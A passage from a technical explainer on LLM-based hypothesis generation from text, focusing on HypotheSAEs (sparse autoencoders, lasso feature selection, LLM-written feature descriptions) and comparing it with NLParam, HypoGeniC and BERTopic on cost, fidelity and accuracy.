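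Zhong and colleagues then repeat a repair step ten times. Each time, the method finds the hypothesis whose removal would raise the loss least, replaces it with a new vector, and trains that vector while holding the other hypotheses fixed. The new vector is therefore trained to capture signal that the others miss. The language model proposes hypotheses to describe the vector, and the candidate with the lowest loss replaces it. In the version Movva and colleagues describe, a new hypothesis stays only if its annotations improve the loss. Unlike HypoGeniC's reward, this test gives almost no credit to a paraphrase of an existing hypothesis.

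The repairs matter more than they might seem to when the outcome is yes/no. With two units, the regression's sum is

w₁(v₁ · e) + w₂(v₂ · e) = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) · e

so the two units together are equivalent to a single vector. The same is true of 20 units. The loss determines their weighted sum but not how to divide it into 20 meaningful parts, and the initial units differ mainly because they start from different random texts. Only once the other hypotheses are yes/no annotations does a new vector have a distinct job. If each round replaces one hypothesis, ten rounds leave at least half of an initial set of 20 in place. This may be one reason for the redundancy that Zhong and colleagues list among the method's weaknesses.

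Their tests also suggest that the repairs help. They built a set of 5,000 news articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a location and a language, to test how well the method recovered those properties. The F1 between the annotations and the true properties was 0.73 for the full method and 0.58 without repairs. It was 0.68 when the method kept the repairs but tried random proposals from the language model instead of candidates that matched a vector. Simply prompting for properties scored 0.51. Random proposals probably did well because the properties were common and easy to guess, and the vectors should matter more when a pattern is unusual.

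In one application, Zhong and colleagues used three hypotheses to explain when people preferred Llama-3-70B's answers to Claude 3 Opus's. Llama did better when the user "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when the query "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The last two hypotheses overlap heavily, but a developer could use all three as they are to choose between the models.

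### Topic labels as a cheap comparison

Any of these methods should beat a topic model. For comparison, Movva and colleagues turned BERTopic into a hypothesis generator. BERTopic groups the training texts by embedding, without using the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from each text's topic, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The analyst adjusts the penalty until 20 topics remain. A language model labels each one after reading a sample of the documents and the topic's most typical terms. This takes only 20 short requests, regardless of the training set's size.

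BERTopic's weakness is that it assigns each text to one topic. A headline that asks a question about climate change can be grouped with climate headlines or with questions, but not both, and embeddings mostly group texts by subject. BERTopic is therefore a fair competitor when the outcome depends on what a text is about, but a poor one when it depends on how the text is written. Even when subject matters, the groups may not match the topics that affect the outcome. On Wikipedia articles whose outcome depended on five known topics, BERTopic produced several overlapping hypotheses about state highways and missed historical battles entirely.

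### Rare patterns and longer prompts

A prompt with a few dozen texts can't reveal a pattern that appears in one text in a hundred. Suppose 1% of Republican passages and 0.4% of Democratic ones discuss a particular court case. Ten passages from each party will most likely contain no mention of it, and a hundred from each will contain about one Republican mention and perhaps a Democratic one. The full Congress training set would contain about 590 Republican mentions and 220 Democratic ones, a difference that any statistical test would detect. Repeating the prompt with new passages doesn't solve this, because the model processes each prompt separately and can't add up mentions across prompts.

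Longer contexts and better reasoning, the obvious remedies, brought no consistent improvement in Xu, Liu and Ai's *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, which provides the best evidence on them. The paper built pairs of collections from summaries of bills in the US Congress, with known differences between the two. In one pair, for example, the health bills might be about mental health in one collection and the drug industry in the other. A language model then had to name the differences after reading 25, 50 or 100 texts from each collection. The paper tested the effect of better reasoning by switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model.

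A comparison within the same experiment suggests that this is because GPT-4.1 could describe a difference well once someone had found the right texts, but was bad at finding the difference in a mixed sample. When Xu and colleagues gave it 20 texts chosen from the two sides of one true difference, its hypotheses scored 0.75 for similarity in meaning to the right answers, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave it 200 texts sampled from all of both collections, its hypotheses scored 0.32. Selecting SAE features first and then naming them scored 0.56.

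The scores for direct prompting were even lower, at 0.13 and 0.07, when the collections also differed in their general mix of subjects. Those figures overstate the failure, because only the specific differences in social policy counted as correct, and a model that named the larger and equally real difference in subjects got no credit. Telling the model which policy area each text belonged to didn't reliably help, which is a reason to control for known variables when choosing the texts rather than in the instructions.

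These experiments used artificial differences in subject matter, and 200 bill summaries fill only a small part of either model's context window. A prompt with several thousand texts might do better. But to find the court case above, the model would have to accurately count a feature across thousands of passages before it had any evidence that the feature mattered. Counting over a whole dataset is easy for a regression, and no result so far suggests that language models do it well.

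### The cost of checking every training text

HypoGeniC and NLParam use the whole training set, which requires many language-model calls. HypoGeniC makes k predictions for every training example. NLParam needs an annotation for each pair of text and candidate, which Zhong and colleagues themselves call slow. With 20 units and three candidates per unit, its first round would need 12 million annotations on Yelp's 200,000 training reviews. Movva and colleagues therefore gave both methods at most 20,000 training texts, still far more than the 200 and 4,748 in the original experiments.

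An analyst can spend less by checking candidates on a random sample, but rare properties are then hard to judge. A property found in 1% of texts appears about 20 times in a sample of 2,000. If the outcome is yes/no and evenly split, the standard error of the positive rate among those 20 texts is 11 percentage points, so only a very large effect would stand out. In 200,000 texts, the property appears about 2,000 times and the standard error is 1.1 points. For a rare property, it is better to sample more of the texts likely to have it. Embeddings can help find these texts inexpensively by ranking the full dataset on similarity to the candidate sentence. The analyst then has to weight the sampled texts so that they still represent the full dataset.

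## Finding candidate features with a sparse autoencoder

In HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the texts into features, a regression selects those associated with the outcome, and a language model then names only the selected features, as in the inflation example. The method works only if each feature tracks one concept, which the entries of an embedding don't do.

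### How sparsity separates mixed concepts

To see why the mixing is hard to undo, imagine an embedding with only two entries and texts that can contain three concepts. A model can still give each concept its own direction:

surprise = (1, 0), climate = (−0.5, 0.87), children = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first entry goes up with surprise and down with climate or children, so a regression weight on it has no single meaning. Knowing the three directions isn't enough to undo the mixing either. A text at (1, 0) could contain surprise and nothing else, but it could also contain two parts surprise, one part climate and one part children, which add up to the same point:

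2 × (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) + (−0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

When there are more concepts than entries in the embedding, many different mixtures of concepts produce the same embedding. An SAE limits the possible mixtures by allowing only a few concepts per text. This is reasonable because one headline mentions very few of the things that headlines can be about. The SAE also has to learn the concepts' directions, which nobody knows in advance.

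The learned directions often match human concepts, though nothing guarantees that they will. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, using the same OpenAI embedding model as Movva and colleagues. One language model named each feature, and a second used the name to predict which abstracts would activate it. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics, depending on the size of the SAE, and between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science. The test was coarse because it used six abstracts per feature, three of which didn't activate the feature at all, so a name that was much too broad could still pass.

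### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For a text with embedding e, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts b_pre, which represents a typical embedding, from the text's embedding and multiplies the result by a matrix with M rows and 1,536 columns. Adding the constants in b_enc gives M scores, one per feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative score to zero. The resulting values are the text's activations, z. With k = 2, for example, the scores (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3) become (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7, 0).

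The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild the embedding from the activations. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the embedding space. If d₁ and d₄ are the first and fourth columns, the example gives

ê = b_dec + 0.9d₁ + 0.7d₄

which is a typical text plus two ingredients. Movva and colleagues use the same vector for b_pre and b_dec, and start it at the geometric median of the training embeddings, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. They also fix the length of every direction at one, which puts the activations of different features on a common scale.

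The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt embedding:

L = ‖e − ê‖²

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this small on average. The outcome, such as clicks or stars, appears nowhere in it.

Some SAEs use a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations instead of a top-k rule. O'Neill and colleagues avoid this penalty because it causes shrinkage, making the activations too low. If the best activation for a feature is a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. The top-k rule doesn't cause shrinkage, and it lets the analyst set the number of active features directly.

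It does tend to leave some features unused. A feature that never reaches the top k contributes nothing to ê, so the reconstruction loss gives training no reason to change it. Movva and colleagues count a feature as dead after 256 batches of 512 texts in a row without a single selection. They then add an auxiliary loss:

L_aux = ‖W_dec z_aux − (e − ê)‖²

Here z_aux contains the activations of the dead features that score highest on the text, up to 2k of them, and e − ê is the part of the embedding that the live features did not reconstruct. The total loss is L + L_aux/32. The extra term pulls dead features towards patterns in the leftover error until some of them score high enough to enter the top k. O'Neill and colleagues used the same term with the same weight, and none of their SAEs had any dead features at the end of training.

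### Choosing M and k

M is the total number of features, and k is the number that can be active on one text. If every text activates k features, the average feature is active on a fraction k/M of the texts.

| Dataset | M | k | Texts activating an average feature | Approximate number in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines, first SAE | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | at most 550 |
| Upworthy headlines, second SAE | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | at most 2,200 |
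| Yelp reviews | 1,024 | 32 | 3.1% | 6,250 |
| Congress speeches | 4,096 | 32 | 0.8% | 890 |

The Congress features are rare enough on average to pick out something like the court case that a prompt with twenty passages would miss.

Only the Congress SAE has more features than the embedding's 1,536 entries. The Yelp and headline SAEs have fewer, although SAEs are usually described as producing more features than the embedding has entries. Movva and colleagues can use small SAEs because they need only the concepts found in one kind of text. An SAE meant to cover everything a large language model represents can have around ten million features.

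Raising M or k makes the features more specific. In Movva and colleagues' example of restaurant reviews, a single feature might respond to any mention of price when M = 16 and k = 4, while high and low prices might get separate features when M = 32. Raising k to 8 as well could let the SAE represent minor properties, such as the number of exclamation marks. But larger SAEs can also produce features that are redundant or impossible to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues found that higher values of M and k improved the reconstruction but made the features harder to name accurately.

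Overly specific features are especially a problem when only 20 hypotheses are allowed. If "mentions prices" splits into thirty features, including one for cheap happy-hour cocktails, 20 features can't cover everything the general one would have. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues therefore trained two SAEs of different sizes and combined their features, 288 in all, which raised the validation AUC.

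A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, does something similar in one network. Its loss averages the errors of several reconstructions, such as one from the first 64 features, one from the first 256 and one from all 1,024, so the early features have to stay general. *Glyph* (2026) uses this design on embeddings of medical images, reports and laboratory results. *HypotheSAEs*, the guide to software by Movva, Peng and colleagues, lists it as an option that they haven't tested thoroughly. Another option, batch top-k, limits the total number of active features across a batch of texts during training, so a long review can have more active features than a short one.

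Movva and colleagues chose M and k by trying different powers of two. For each pair, they picked the 20 most useful features and measured how well these predicted the outcome on the validation set. The outcome therefore influences the choice of M and k, but not the SAE's training. For analysts who don't want to search, the guide suggests M = 64 and k = 4 for about 1,000 texts, (256, 8) for 10,000 and (1024, 8) for 100,000. M should grow with the dataset, while k depends more on how much a single text contains. Documents longer than about 500 words are better split or summarised first.

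### Selecting features that predict the outcome

Before training an SAE, the guide recommends using a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large squared weights) to check that the embeddings predict the outcome at all. Calculating a recovered share requires a benchmark predictor anyway, so this check adds no work. If the regression can't predict the outcome on held-out texts, the SAE's features probably won't either.

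A trained SAE turns N training texts into a table Z with N rows and M columns. To select features, Movva and colleagues fit a regression with an L1 penalty, also called a lasso, which chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

where y contains the outcomes and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For yes/no outcomes, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. Ridge regression charges almost nothing for a tiny weight, so it leaves nearly every feature with one. The L1 penalty charges in proportion to the weight from the start, so a feature that improves the fit by less than this charge gets a weight of exactly zero.

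A larger λ leaves fewer features, so Movva and colleagues use a binary search to find a value that leaves exactly H. Suppose H is 20, and a λ of 0.01 leaves 60 features while a λ of 0.04 leaves 9. The next value to try is the midpoint, 0.025. If that leaves 14, the right value lies between 0.01 and 0.025, so the next try is the midpoint of that range. This repeats until exactly 20 features remain.

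The L1 regression fits all features together. If two features both respond to rude waiters, the second adds little once the first is in the model, so it will often drop out. The software also offers two faster methods that score each feature separately and would tend to keep both. One uses the feature's correlation with the outcome, and the other uses a separation score, here the difference in mean outcome between the texts that activate the feature most and texts that don't activate it.

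Correlation and the separation score can rank rare features differently. For a yes/no feature present in a fraction p of texts, with a difference S in mean outcome, the size of the correlation is proportional to S√(p(1 − p)). A complaint that appears in 1% of reviews and goes with 1 star less gives a value of 0.10, while one that appears in 30% of reviews and goes with 0.3 stars less gives 0.14. Correlation therefore ranks the common complaint first, while the separation score ranks the rare one far ahead. The common complaint is worth more for a high recovered share, but a researcher looking for surprising patterns might prefer the rare one. The guide gives correlation as the default in one place and the separation score in another, so setting the method explicitly is safer. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* points out that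 any statistical model can select the features, including one that controls for known variables.

For headline pairs, the regression uses differences in activation, just as it can use differences between yes/no answers. Movva and colleagues train the SAE on individual headlines, compute the activations of headlines A and B separately, and subtract:

ΔZ = Z_A − Z_B

The regression then uses ΔZ to predict whether A got the higher click rate. If both headlines activate a climate feature equally, its entry is 0, and the popularity of climate stories can't affect the selection. A subject can still be selected when only one headline mentions it.

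### What learning without outcomes gains and loses

Training the SAE doesn't require outcomes, so an agency with 100,000 case notes but known outcomes for only 5,000 could train it on all the notes and use the 5,000 to select features. It could later reuse the same features for a different outcome. Noisy outcomes can lead to a bad choice of features but can't distort the features themselves. NLParam, by contrast, uses the outcome to shape its units from the start.

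An SAE learns whatever features help rebuild the embeddings, so it may not learn a separate feature for a turn of phrase that affects clicks but hardly changes the embedding. On the headlines, going from the embeddings to the SAE features loses more accuracy than any later step.

### Costs on the Congress speeches

Movva and colleagues recorded what each method needed to generate 20 hypotheses from the Congress speeches. The dollar figures use OpenAI's prices from January 2025.

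| Method | Training texts | Minutes | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 114K | 18 | 7.4 million | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs, one unchecked name per feature | 114K | 8 | 0.1 million | $0.15 |
| NLParam | up to 20K | 905 | 417 million | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | up to 20K | 575 | 72 million | $11.02 |
| BERTopic | 114K | 3 | 0.1 million | $0.19 |

NLParam took 50 times as long as HypotheSAEs and cost 54 times as much, on less than a fifth of the texts. HypoGeniC took 32 times as long and cost 8.5 times as much. The gap comes from annotation. Once the SAE is trained, it computes all 4,096 activations for a speech in a single pass, without a language model. HypotheSAEs needs annotations only to check the names it gives features. It tests three candidate names for each of 20 features on 200 texts per name, which takes 12,000 annotations regardless of the dataset's size.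 The number of annotations that NLParam and HypoGeniC need grows with the training set.

The times include training the SAE on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. A laptop can also train it, but more slowly. Prices have changed since then, but the difference in the amount of work remains.

When finding hypotheses is this cheap, most of the money goes on testing them. In a newer example in the guide, finding hypotheses from 20,000 Yelp reviews costs about $0.40, while annotating 2,000 held-out reviews for 20 hypotheses costs $3.50. At the same price per annotation, annotating the 12,000 held-out Congress passages for 20 hypotheses would cost about $21. Testing is necessary whichever method is used, so an analyst who switches from HypoGeniC to HypotheSAEs saves a smaller share of the study's total cost than the table suggests.

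### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

SAEs became popular for studying the internal workings of language models, but then did badly in several large tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's own internal numbers, even with scarce data, noisy labels or very uneven classes. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that four simpler methods beat an SAE at detecting concepts in text, and that prompting and fine-tuning beat an SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in response to this research.

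Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept these results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, but argue that they concern a different task. The failed tests required the SAE to detect or act on a concept the researcher had named in advance, whereas in hypothesis generation the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. The concept itself may be familiar, like surprise, but the researcher doesn't yet know that it predicts clicks.

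They also explain why SAEs perform worse as classifiers. The activations are computed from the original numbers, so they can't contain any information that those numbers lack, and the reconstruction usually loses some. The same is true in hypothesis generation, so there is no reason to expect an SAE to make a predictor more accurate. An SAE is useful because it provides a list of candidates that people can read. HypotheSAEs also drops the activations after naming the features and tests the names with fresh annotations. A surprise feature that misses half of the surprising headlines would ruin a classifier that relied on it, but the annotator model can still find the headlines it missed.

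There is some direct evidence that the SAE helps. Peng and colleagues report that hypotheses from SAE features did better than hypotheses from embedding entries selected in the same way. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid ten generated texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their SAE method found the combinations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them in only some orderings of the texts. Neel Nanda is an author of both this paper and the negative study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two sides may disagree less than it appears.

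The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't explain every negative result, though. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for spurious correlations and poor-quality data, which are arguably cases of discovering unknowns. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results. Peng and Movva also developed HypotheSAEs, so they aren't neutral. Testing the names catches only bad hypotheses, not missing ones, because no later step will propose a concept that the SAE has no feature for. The Congress SAE has features for North Dakota, the postal service and people named Katie or Kathryn, but no one can tell from a list like this which concepts are missing.

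SAEs still seem worth using to generate hypotheses, mainly because they take little compute to train and the hypotheses are then tested independently. Someone who already has hypotheses can go straight to annotation, and the embeddings are a better choice for someone who only needs predictions.

### When a pretrained SAE is enough

An analyst can also use an SAE that someone else trained on other texts. Jiang and colleagues used one with 65,536 features, trained on the internal numbers of Llama 3.3 70B as it processed a large collection of chatbot conversations. Llama processes each new document, and the document's value for a feature is the highest activation on any of its tokens (words or parts of words). *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also uses an SAE trained on an outside corpus.

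A pretrained SAE is most useful for small datasets. With 1,000 texts, the guide's rule of thumb allows 64 features, which will be broad, and with 200 texts there is little point in training a new SAE. A pretrained SAE can have features for concepts that occur in only five texts. It also gives every dataset the same features, so an analyst can compare this year's complaints with last year's without matching two sets of features.

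The new texts have to go through the same model that produced the SAE's training data, because each model's embeddings have different axes and weights learned on one are meaningless on another. The SAE should also be trained on reasonably similar texts. For example, one trained on chatbot conversations may have few features for US Senate procedure. Document length can also be a limit, since the service that Jiang and colleagues used accepts at most 2,048 tokens per document.

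Ready-made feature names also need checking, because they describe what activates a feature in general text. About 61,500 of the 65,536 features came with such a name. When Jiang and colleagues compared answers written in different tones, one of the top features for an organised tone had a name about transitions between questions and answers in educational material. The researchers sometimes had a language model rename features based on the new texts, and HypotheSAEs does this for every selected feature.

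Selecting from so many features is also riskier on a small dataset. If none of 61,500 features were related to the outcome, about 3,000 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. The analyst can shorten the list before looking at the outcomes by dropping every feature that is active on fewer than, say, ten texts.

With tens of thousands of texts, training a new SAE takes minutes, and its features will fit the dataset better than those of an existing SAE. With a mid-sized dataset, the analyst can try both, select 20 features from each, and keep the set that predicts better on the validation texts. Movva and colleagues use the same test to choose M and k.

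## Turning selected features into sentences

After the selection step, an analyst has 20 predictive features but knows each one only as a column of activations. The interpreter model then writes a sentence describing each feature. The later steps use only these sentences, so a predictive feature is wasted if its description is poor.

### Writing three candidates and keeping one

For each selected feature, Movva and colleagues do the following:

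1. Take the training texts that activate the feature. Draw 10 at random from the tenth with the highest activations and 10 from the tenth with the lowest, and cut each text to 256 words.
2. Show both groups to the interpreter model (GPT-4o) and ask for one property that the strongly activating texts have and the weakly activating ones lack.
3. Repeat with newly drawn texts until there are three candidate sentences.
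4. Have the annotator model (GPT-4o-mini) check each candidate on 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts. Keep the candidate with the highest F1.

The prompt asks the interpreter model for a concrete description that is as specific as possible while still fitting every strongly activating text. If those texts all mention golden or Labrador retrievers, for example, the description should be "mentions retriever dogs" rather than "mentions dogs". The prompt contains no star ratings, clicks or party labels, so the model can't use its own ideas about what makes a review negative.

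F1 combines two rates. In step 4, recall is the share of strongly activating texts that have the property, and precision is the share of texts with the property that are strongly activating:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A sentence that is true of 80 of the 100 strong texts and 25 of the 100 weak ones has a recall of 0.80, a precision of 80/105 = 0.76 and an F1 of 0.78. That is only 0.11 higher than the F1 of "is a restaurant review", which is true of all 200 texts (precision 0.5, recall 1, F1 0.67). A sentence can still be useful if it scores below 0.67. One that is true of 40 strong texts and no weak ones has an F1 of only 0.57, but it describes part of the feature with perfect precision. Checking precision and recall separately helps avoid discarding such sentences.

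### How much predictive power a sentence can lose

Movva and colleagues prove that a sentence that matches a predictive feature closely enough must be predictive too. Their result uses the separation score S, the difference in mean outcome between texts with and without a property, ignoring its sign. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

|S(hypothesis) − S(feature)| ≤ δ

where

δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[no property], Pr[no feature])

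A text has the feature if the feature's activation on it is above some threshold. Recall is the share of texts with the feature that also have the property, and precision is the share of texts with the property that also have the feature. The two probabilities in the denominator are the share of all texts that lack the property and the share that lack the feature. Both are close to 1 when the feature and the property are rare, so δ is then roughly one minus the lower of recall and precision.

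The proof compares the texts that have the property with the texts that have the feature. Let m = 1 − recall, the share of the feature's texts that the sentence misses, and let f = 1 − precision, the share of the sentence's texts that lack the feature. Let a be the mean outcome of texts with both, b of texts with only the property, and c of texts with only the feature. The two means are

with the property: (1 − f)a + fb

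with the feature: (1 − m)a + mc

and their difference is (m − f)a + fb − mc. Since a, b and c all lie between 0 and 1, trying the extreme values shows that this difference can't be larger than m or f, whichever is greater, in either direction. Call that limit E. It equals 1 − min(recall, precision), the numerator of δ.

The same argument applies to the texts without the property and the texts without the feature. The mismatched texts are the same ones as before, but they now form part of different groups. If q is the denominator of δ, the difference between these two means is at most E(1 − q)/q. A separation score is one mean minus another, so in the worst case the two errors add up:

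E + E(1 − q)/q = E/q = δ

Suppose a feature of Yelp reviews is associated with a drop of 2.2 stars, about as large as the rating differences for several hypotheses that Movva and colleagues found. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so this is a separation of 2.2/4 = 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. If precision and recall are both 0.8, and a fifth of reviews have the feature, then a fifth also have the property and δ = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The sentence must then have a separation of at least 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, or 1.2 stars. Calculating this bound requires no ratings beyond those used to assess the feature.

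On the Upworthy headlines, a feature typically has a separation of 0.15. With a recall of 0.8, δ is at least 0.2, because its denominator can't exceed 1. The guaranteed separation is therefore at most 0.15 − 0.2, which is below zero, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any separation. If 5% of headlines had the feature, precision and recall would both have to exceed 0.86 for the inequality to guarantee any. Only one of the 15 headline hypotheses that Movva and colleagues report as significant has a separation above 0.16.

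A sentence can still be good when the bound is empty, because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which the mismatched headlines are winners or losers in whatever way most reduces the separation. If the sentence instead adds no information about clicks beyond what the feature provides, then with precision and recall at 0.8 and a feature on 5% of headlines, the separation would fall from 0.15 to about 0.12. The inequality is a good reason to care about fidelity, but when outcomes are noisy, the sentence itself still needs to be tested.

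### The F1 in practice is not the theorem's δ

The precision and recall from step 4 can't be used in the formula for δ, because step 4 counts weakly activating texts as negatives. In the theorem, those texts have the feature if the threshold is zero. A sentence that is true of exactly the texts that activate the feature would then have a δ of 0 but an F1 of only 0.67.

Step 4 also leaves out the texts that don't activate the feature, which make up 97% of reviews for an average feature in the Yelp SAE. Suppose a feature is active on 3% of reviews, and a sentence is true of 80% of those and 5% of the rest. In a sample with 100 active and 100 inactive reviews, the sentence's precision is 80/85, or 0.94. In the full dataset, 2.4% of reviews activate the feature and fit the sentence, while 4.85% fit the sentence without activating the feature, so precision is 0.33 and δ is 0.72. With that δ, the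 bound would give no information even for the Yelp feature above.

Low precision of this kind can be harmless or even helpful, because the annotator model may be finding complaints that the feature missed. But if the model answers yes too readily, the extra reviews it marks are noise. Reading 20 of them should show which is happening.

An analyst can estimate δ properly by annotating random samples of active and inactive texts and weighting each sample by how common that group is. The inactive sample has to be large. With 100 inactive reviews, a 5% rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the precision in this example ranges from 0.26 to 0.47 within one standard error of that rate.

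Research on features inside language models suggests some better ways to test descriptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 examples from all four quartiles of activation and 50 random inactive ones. It adds a harder set of examples in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. Two language models write descriptions and test each other's, which guards against descriptions that work only for the model that wrote them.

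Tests of descriptions should also be checked for how high a score is possible without a real description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test in which a language model decides whether marked words in a passage fit a description. A rule that only checked whether the middle word was marked reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the language models that read the descriptions. Whole reviews have no marked words, so this shortcut can't affect HypotheSAEs, but Chen's remedy still applies. It is to report each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the description, and next to the score of a description taken from another feature. For the F1 in step 4, the best rule that ignores the description scores at least 0.67. A description taken from another feature could score high on Yelp, where a sentence about rude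 staff might do fairly well on a feature for slow service.

Several features can also end up with nearly the same sentence. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) found only 235 distinct labels among 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, with "plural nouns" used for 101 of them. Those features came from many layers of two language models, so repeated labels were more likely than in a single SAE trained on embeddings. Still, the Yelp hypotheses include both "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". Both were significant in the same regression, so they aren't complete duplicates, but they take up two of the 20 places with very similar sentences.

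McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect this problem. For a feature and one of its close neighbours, the analyst takes pairs of texts in which one text activates only the feature and the other only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the annotator model rates the feature's sentence as a better fit for the text that activates the feature. A sentence that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. McCann hasn't tried the score on real descriptions, but it would take little compute for 20 selected features.

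### Good and bad sentences for the same Yelp features

Movva and colleagues tested directly whether higher fidelity leads to better predictions. They took the 20 most predictive features on Yelp and generated ten candidate sentences for each. They then made one set from the candidates with the highest F1 and another from those with the lowest, and annotated all 10,000 held-out reviews with both sets.

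| | Highest F1 of ten | Lowest F1 of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Median F1 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Held-out R² with all 20 sentences | 0.76 | 0.61 |

For 17 of the 20 features, the sentence with the higher F1 was also the better predictor (p = 0.002). The naive baseline for R² is 0, so the worse set of sentences would recover a fifth less of the accuracy than the better set, whatever the benchmark. Both sets describe the same features, so the whole difference comes from the wording.

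For example, one feature's best candidate was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", with an F1 of 0.79 and an R² of 0.10 on its own. The worst described the restaurant or its management trying to deal with a problem or complaint, and had an R² of 0.003. A language model could plausibly write either sentence after reading the same angry reviews about refunds. But the second also fits reviews by customers who were delighted that the manager replaced a cold dish, which may be why it barely predicts the rating.

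Some of the gap in F1 between the best and worst sentences is due to chance. An F1 near 0.79 on 200 texts has a standard error of about 0.03, so ten equally good sentences, each tested on its own sample, would typically show a gap of about 0.09. The actual gap is 0.26. This gap exaggerates what an analyst would gain from choosing carefully, because even a careless choice would usually be better than the worst of the ten.

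Choosing a candidate by F1 is better than choosing the one that best predicts the outcome. On 200 headlines, half with the property and half without, the standard error of a separation score is 0.07, which is half the size of a typical headline effect. F1 is much more informative for the same number of annotations, because a feature's activations aren't affected by the random variation in clicks. Choosing by F1 also can't overfit the outcome, because F1 is calculated without it.

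How fidelity is measured seems to matter less. Movva and colleagues also tried choosing sentences by the R² between annotations and activations on 100 top-activating and 100 random texts, and the resulting hypotheses were not significantly better or worse.

### Which prompt settings matter

Movva and colleagues chose the settings by changing one at a time and comparing F1 on the top 100 Yelp features. The standard version uses three candidates, 20 texts in two groups, and a temperature (the setting for randomness in the model's output) of 0.7.

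| Change to the standard version | Change in mean F1 |
|---|---|
| One candidate | −0.04 |
| Five candidates | +0.01 |
| One list sorted by activation, with the values shown | −0.06 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step before answering) | −0.03, not significant |
| 10 texts in total | −0.03 |
| 50 texts in total | no effect |
| Temperature of 0 or 1 | −0.01, not significant |
| Top-activating and random texts | no significant effect |

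The format has the largest effect. Two plain groups work better than a sorted list with numbers, the format Zhong and colleagues used for NLParam. Going from three candidates to five helps so little that it is hardly worth the extra annotations.

Even going from one candidate to three helps only modestly. In the best-versus-worst experiment, a 0.26 difference in F1 came with a 0.15 difference in R², so a gain of 0.04 in F1 might correspond to about 0.02 in R². On the Congress speeches, a single unchecked sentence per feature gave the same AUC of 0.70, with 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15. An analyst on a tight budget can skip the check, although a bad sentence like the one about complaints would then go unnoticed until the final test.

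All of these results come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In the current guide to their software, Movva and colleagues use GPT-5.2 as the default interpreter model and GPT-5-mini as the default annotator model. The default procedure is also simpler: the interpreter writes one candidate per feature after comparing the ten top-activating texts with ten that don't activate the feature. The guide doesn't include new ablations, so it is unclear which of the old findings still hold. The finding about chain of thought is the most doubtful, because GPT-4o sometimes failed to produce any sentence when asked to reason first, and Movva and colleagues thought that reasoning models might do better.

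In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a language model test its own descriptions of features inside language models and revise them up to four times. For each description, it wrote 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then measured the feature's actual activations on them. In one case, this changed a description about technology and troubleshooting into one about informal French in troubleshooting.

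A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each feature had four revisions and only one original, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five descriptions were equally good. The comparison therefore doesn't show that revising works better than asking for five descriptions and keeping the best. The Claude figure also comes from only 60 features.

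Writing test texts is still a good idea for HypotheSAEs because it takes almost no effort. An analyst who suspects that a feature responds to refunds can write a friendly review that mentions a refund and an angry one that doesn't, embed both, and see which one activates the feature.

### Choosing how specific a sentence should be

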